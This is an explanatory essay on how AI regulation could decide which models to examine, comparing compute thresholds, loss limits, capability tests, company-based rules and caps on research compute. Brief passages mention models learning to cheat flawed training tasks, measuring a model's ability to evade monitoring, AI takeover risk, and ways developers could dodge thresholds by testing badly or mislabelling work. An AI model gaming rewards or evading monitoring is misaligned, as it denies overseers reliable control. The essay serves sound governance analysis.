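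Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median was 21% for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring, and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% for risk treatment but only 39% for analysis and evaluation, so setting better thresholds will require more than copying competitors.

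Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A developer can't set a safety margin until it has decided what level is dangerous, because the margin is subtracted from that level. But the category scores cover much besides enhancements, and they measure written commitments rather than what companies do. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the study. The results are good evidence that outsiders couldn't predict the companies' decisions from their frameworks, but weaker evidence about how carefully the companies test.

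### The cost of a wide margin

A margin can also be expressed as time. If the horizon doubles every d months, a margin of M starts protections

d × log₂(M)

months before the model is expected to reach the dangerous level. The full margin of 9.5 in the earlier example comes to almost 12 months at the current rate. During that year, the safeguards may block legitimate biologists and security researchers, and a company that delays its release may lose customers to a less careful one. If the true elicitation gap is small, much of this cost buys no safety.

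A developer that keeps the parameters on its own servers can accept a narrower margin, because it can correct a mistake. Davidson and colleagues note that a company can monitor how customers use and enhance its model, then limit access or remove features if someone finds a dangerous improvement. This works only while the parameters stay secure and the company is watching for the right things.

Nobody can withdraw open weights, so the safety margin has to cover the whole time that people might use the model. Suppose outsiders' methods double the model's horizon every year (an invented rate). Over three years the horizon would grow by a factor of 8, and an elicitation gap of 2 raises the required margin to a factor of 16. If the dangerous level is 40 hours, the developer should release the model only if its measured horizon is below 2.5 hours.

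That limit would rule out many useful models, and supporters of open release can fairly object that much stronger ones will exist three years later. The objection is good if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, but weaker if the stronger models have effective safeguards, because the old open model might then be the best one available to attackers. Comparing a release only with what competitors already offer is also a problem because, as Stelling and colleagues warn, companies that measure risk relative to each other can all lower their standards together.

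A developer can replace some of the guesswork with evidence by fine-tuning the model to maximize its dangerous capabilities before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It could also offer the model through its own servers for several months, study the enhancements that users find, and retest before publishing the parameters. This trial would reveal more about prompts and scaffolding than about fine-tuning. The developer would still need a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet.

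## Alternatives to a single compute threshold

Four questions help in comparing the alternatives. Can a developer know the result before training a model? Can outsiders check it? Does the measurement change when post-training makes a model more capable? How could a company evade it?

| Trigger or limit | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Registers post-training gains? | A way round it |
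|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Yes | Largely, from records of chip use | Only the compute behind them | Distil a larger model |
| Separate limit on post-training compute | Yes | With difficulty | Partly | Fine-tune on another model's answers |
| Formula combining training and inference compute | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the weights are right | Assume that users will spend few tokens |
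| Limit on pretraining loss | Roughly, by forecast | Only with shared test text | No | Make the loss look worse |
| Capability tests or an index | No | Yes, with access to the model | Yes | Test badly |
| Company's size or research budget | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Covers all its models | Split up the company |
| Limit on compute for capability research | Yes | Only from inside the company | Only the compute behind them | Mislabel the research |

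### A lower line at 10²⁵

The simplest change is to lower the training-compute threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, a tenth of California's. That month, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the measures safety advocates had mostly backed until then, such as transparency laws, were not enough. In October, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. It treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

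David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he raised the subject again on 30 November, arguing that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with the leading models.

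The comparison with 10²⁷ FLOP exaggerates how far the proposed threshold is below leading models. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some of them advanced the frontier, so the gap can be less than tenfold. Sacks's argument about the future is better supported. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million at 2024 rental prices, which many start-ups could afford, and more of them will be able to as chips improve. Lawmakers could exempt small firms with a revenue condition like California's, but then a small firm could release a dangerous model without having to meet any of the duties.

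Both sides have money at stake. Sacks invests in start-ups. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower development. A leader may gain from rules that hold everyone back, but Anthropic expected the lower threshold to affect it more than most companies.

A lower threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's central guess, lowering the threshold tenfold keeps it useful for only one more year. It also still counts an operation of reinforcement learning the same as an operation of pre-training.

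### Counting post-training separately

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligence, has drafted an international treaty with a separate limit on post-training compute. MIRI argues that this limit must be much lower than the one for training as a whole, because a small amount of post-training can add a great deal of ability.

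Three reasoning models from 2025 show how hard it is to choose a compute limit. A hypothetical limit of 3 × 10²³ FLOP would cover DeepSeek-R1 but not Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra or Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. To cover all three, the limit would have to be below 10²⁰ FLOP, which cost about $70 at 2024 prices, so it would also cover a vast number of student and hobby projects. Nvidia and Microsoft also fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by other companies' models, which a compute limit hardly reflects.

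A developer could also move reasoning problems into pre-training or mid-training, where they would count towards the higher limit. Inspectors would find post-training harder to detect from outside because much of it consists of generating text, which looks like ordinary use of a model.

Ord suggests a two-part rule. It would cover models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, if their post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. R1's base model took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule would have covered R1. Ord warns that the rule adds complexity and blurs the clear lines that make thresholds work. It has also become less selective since he proposed it in October 2025, because reasoning training is now standard. For most new models, the second part would lower the threshold to 10²⁴.

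### A formula for training and inference together

Regulators could avoid a separate line for each kind of compute by converting them all into one figure. Ord's exchange rates are enough to build a simple formula:

E = C × (R / R₀)^r × (T / T₀)^t

E is the effective compute, C is the pre-training compute, R is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and T is the number of tokens the model may use on a task. R₀ and T₀ are reference amounts, for instance those of a typical 2024 model. The weights r and t set how much R and T count. If r were 1, ten times as much reinforcement learning would be worth ten times as much pre-training.

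In Ord's governance report, a tenfold increase in inference compute has the same effect as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute, which puts t between 0.48 and 1. In his example, a 10²⁴ FLOP model performs like a 10²⁷ FLOP model by using 10,000 times more inference compute, which implies a t of 0.75. He has separately estimated that reinforcement learning compute must grow a thousandfold to match a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, so r would be about 0.33. One of his critics estimates that it must grow 30- to 100-fold, which gives an r of 0.5 to 0.68.

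Suppose a model has 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, 100 times the reference amount of reinforcement learning and 100 times the reference number of tokens. With the lowest weights, its effective compute is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the highest, it is 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 50 times as much. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would cover the model under the highest weights and exempt it under the lowest, by a wide margin in both cases, so the result would depend on whose estimate of the weights the regulator accepted.

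To narrow that range, researchers would need several base models of different sizes, each trained with several amounts of reinforcement learning and tested with several token budgets. With four of each, they would have to train 16 models and test every model at four budgets. The tests would have to cover the dangerous abilities, since weights estimated from mathematics tests may be wrong for biology. Researchers would have to repeat this work as methods improved. Only the leading developers have suitable base models, and they keep most such results secret.

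Even good data might not fit the formula. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use longer reasoning, so t probably rises with R, but the formula treats them as independent. Ord also notes that gains from inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so the formula would need a ceiling. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a search through a network of skills. In this framework, the best way to use inference compute depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability, so no single value of t would suit every case.

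The number of tokens isn't fixed before release either, because users choose it. A regulator would have to assume a standard budget, such as what a well-funded attacker could afford. Otherwise, a developer could lower its score by assuming modest use. The formula is probably more useful for deciding which models to examine first than for deciding who has legal duties.

### Pachocki's case for limits on loss

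Pretraining loss falls when a developer uses better data or algorithms as well as when it uses more compute, so it can reveal a stronger base model that a count of operations would miss. Pachocki argued in November 2026 that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to set shared safety standards. In Kaplan's restatement of the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

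Pachocki bases his case on what happened at earlier levels of loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year. If he is right about the levels, companies have little time to agree on a limit.

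Loss is also convenient to monitor. Developers can forecast it from smaller runs, track it during training and stop before they reach a limit. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural metric for many schemes to pace AI development.

Choosing the limit is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers know what happened at a loss of 0.76 because they trained a model that reached it, but a safety limit has to be set before the dangerous ability appears.

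Forecasters can try to predict the ability by fitting a curve that converts loss into a test score. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the usual form:

score = d + a / (1 + e^(−b(L₀ − L)))

L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway up the curve, and b is the steepness. d is the lowest possible score, and a is the most the score can rise above d. Better post-training can raise L₀, which lets a model reach the same score with a weaker base. Suppose d is 0, a is 100, b is 50 and L₀ is 0.80. A model held at a loss limit of 0.82 scores 27. If better post-training raises L₀ to 0.86, the same base model scores 88 without crossing the limit.

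### Kaplan's objections and his own proposal

That example illustrates Kaplan's main objection, that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index. Pachocki can reply that he never proposed relying on loss alone. But a company would then have to use the other measurements to catch models like o3, and it would know the results of those measurements only after post-training.

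Kaplan's other two objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports in Chinese, concern how companies would respond to a limit. He thinks a developer could change its training in ways that worsened the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Loss per token, for example, depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. If a model's tokens average four characters and its loss is 0.80 per token, its loss per character is 0.20. With tokens that average 4.5 characters, an equally good model has a loss of 0.90 per token and appears to comply easily with a limit that bars losses below 0.80.

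An independent body could prevent that trick by measuring loss per character on text that no developer had seen. A common limit would require something similar anyway, because the companies' figures aren't comparable now. Mowshowitz thinks figures that can't be compared are acceptable at first, since the trend across each company's own models matters most. A company could use such figures to keep a promise to itself, but rivals couldn't use them to know that they had stopped at the same place. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) observes that OpenAI's essays on the subject name no outside verifier.

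Kaplan also expects that companies held back in pre-training would put more into reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to cheat if a flawed task rewards cheating. Anthropic says it has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's concern is a good reason not to limit loss alone, but a weaker reason to leave loss out of a wider agreement, since companies were scaling up reinforcement learning quickly without any limit on pre-training.

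Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: the abilities of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies to provide checks. The measurements could also support the waiting period that Amodei wants after a company trains a new frontier model. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had never named a concrete metric. Kaplan's list partly addresses this complaint, but it gives up much of the early warning that made loss attractive.

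Neither company is neutral. OpenAI's leaders wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", and common limits would burden its rivals too. But Kaplan's position isn't simply convenient for Anthropic, because his proposal would count the results of reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss alone would have left the company free to expand.

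### Testing the finished model

Regulators could test what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. Ord suggests thresholds based on such tests, run with a large inference budget. He notes that the EU could adopt these thresholds under the AI Act, but California couldn't under SB 53.

The trigger could be a test of one dangerous ability or a general index. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, favours an index such as Epoch AI's ECI for measuring overall progress. The government would use the score to adjust other limits on companies. Some of the benchmarks would stay private so that developers couldn't train for them.

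The online essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that equal steps on an index like the ECI needn't be equal steps in ability. It compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase as going from 85 to 100. It also says that researchers design benchmarks around existing models, so two measures can appear to accelerate together for the same artificial reason. These problems are serious for a rule about how fast a company may progress, but they matter less for a fixed trigger, which only needs the index to rank more capable models above less capable ones.

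A fixed trigger has a different weakness because the index is an average, which can hide unusual strength in one area. Claude Mythos Preview was far above trend on hacking tests but roughly on trend in general software ability. Direct tests of hacking and biology are therefore better triggers for duties that concern those dangers.

Tests of either kind give a result only once the model exists, when someone could already steal it or use it inside the company. A developer that faces expensive duties above a certain score also has a reason to test with too few tokens or poor scaffolding. This is less of a problem for public benchmarks, because companies advertise their scores on them. Companies don't advertise high scores for help with biological weapons, so outside evaluators need enough access and time to run those tests properly.

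### Rules for companies

A law could also apply to a company because of its size or research budget and cover everything it develops. Ord thinks inference scaling may strengthen the case for this entity-based approach, which Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan set out in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He worries that a company could make its internal models much more capable through repeated rounds of reasoning and retraining without anyone outside knowing. An entity-based law could require regular reports that include these internal models, which a rule about models placed on the market wouldn't cover.

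The test is easy to apply because a company knows its budget in advance and auditors already check its accounts. A more efficient training method wouldn't take the company's models out of scope. The test would also meet Sacks's demand that rules apply only to true frontier companies.

But a small company's budget doesn't indicate what its model can do. A hypothetical threshold of $1 billion a year in research compute would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but missed the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, each of which spent less than a quarter of that amount over roughly a year. A company that distils a leading model or fine-tunes an open one could spend far less. Companies might also split their research among subsidiaries or partners to stay below the threshold, though tax and competition laws already have ways to treat related companies as one.

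A company rule therefore suits risks that arise inside large laboratories, such as loss of control during automated research. It does little to stop a small developer from releasing a model that can help someone build a biological weapon.

### Limiting the share of compute for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Under a stricter allocation, capability research falls to 19%, serving customers rises to 51%, and safety work and safeguards also get more compute.

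A longer version by Dean and Larsen (2026) sets out how companies would report and auditors check the figures:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours and details of the model and data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capability research.
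4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

Any work that improves capabilities counts, even if it also improves safety. The total therefore includes the experiments and unreleased models that ordinary compute thresholds leave out. Limiting the total can slow a company down, but the total can't identify a dangerous model because it doesn't show what any particular model can do.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. Simple arithmetic gives a similar delay. Cutting research's share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, and if the company's total compute grows fourfold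 a year, research compute returns to its old level after about 13 months. A cap on the amount of research compute rather than its share would last longer, but companies would then need permission for every increase in chips for research.

The sorting is the weak point because some work could fit either category. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could be safety work or product development, and a company under pressure will tend to choose the convenient label. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and they worry most about mislabelled research and work done on computers outside the company. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15%, the most the cap allows, could be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap.

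Lifland and colleagues propose a rule that would avoid some of these disputes. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety work, because a company would have little reason to put secret capability research in that category if it had to publish it. The remaining 5% would be an extremely severe limit for companies that now use most of their compute for research.

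The same proposals include a delay of perhaps nine months before companies can use a model for AI research. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a model held back that long would have a time horizon about a sixth as long as the newest model's. Lifland and colleagues would ideally replace all these measures with a direct limit on risk, judged by independent assessors. Their example is a maximum existential risk of 1% a month, which compounds to more than 11% a year. They concede that such judgements are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

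### The triggers in the federal bills

Anthropic's draft bill uses separate criteria for covering a model and for blocking it. A model counts as a frontier system if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The government could block a frontier system's release or use only if the system posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

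This would capture gains from post-training once a model was above the compute line, because the harm it might cause doesn't depend on how the developer trained it. But "imminent" is a demanding condition, since a test might show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen without showing that anyone is about to try. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

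In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Most of these concern what models can do or how companies develop them, so a FLOP count could at most determine who is covered. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes Amodei's position that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, with states free to go further and companies still liable for harm they negligently cause. Liability applies to models of any size, so it provides some protection when a law's trigger misses a dangerous model, though usually only after the harm has occurred.

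Hashim considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a revised version of that act and two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These powers depend on what a model can do, but each proposal would still need a way to decide which models are advanced enough to evaluate.

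### Using compute to choose what to test

Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that laws around the world assumed progress would come from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Less than two years later, pre-training is improving quickly again. A law tied to whichever stage of training currently matters most would already have needed rewriting twice. This favours using compute to determine who must test a model, and the test results to determine which duties apply.

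Such a system could work as follows:

1. Before a run, a developer estimates its total compute, including post-training and the generation of training data. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, it notifies the regulator.
2. Companies with very large research budgets report all their leading models, including internal ones, whatever compute they used.
3. Outside evaluators test the models for specific dangerous abilities, with generous token budgets and, where attackers could do the same, fine-tuning.
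4. A model with low scores gets only a date for its next test. One near a dangerous level needs stronger security and monitoring, and one above it can't go on general release without adequate safeguards.

The developer knows before training whether it will have to test its model, and its further duties depend on the results, which reflect post-training gains. Sacks's objection is also much weaker if crossing the compute threshold leads only to a test. Running AISI's hacking exercises five times would cost about 0.05% as much as renting the chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Staff time and biology tests would add a good deal more, but a regulator could pay for the tests and impose the expensive duties only on developers whose models prove dangerous.

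The first step limits how well the whole system can work. If the filter selects a share f of all dangerous models, and the tests identify a share s of those, then

share of dangerous models found = f × s

If a compute threshold selects 60% of dangerous models for testing, and the tests identify 90% of those, the system finds 54% of dangerous models. Perfect tests would raise that only to 60%, while a lower threshold that selected 90% of dangerous models would raise it to 81%. It therefore makes sense to keep the compute threshold low and the duties attached to it light.

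Adding the rule for large companies has limited benefit, because the companies with the largest budgets also tend to train the largest models. A better addition would be a rule that covers models distilled or fine-tuned from one already found to be dangerous, since these can inherit its abilities with very little compute. Regulators would also need the power to order tests of any model when there is evidence that it is dangerous, though this evidence may come too late if a small developer has already published the model's parameters.

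Loss could provide an additional warning during training. It gives something like a lower bound on a model's ability, so an unexpectedly low loss would be a good reason to test the model early, before post-training makes it more capable. Developers should test a model even if its loss is high, because reinforcement learning may still make it as capable as a model with lower loss.
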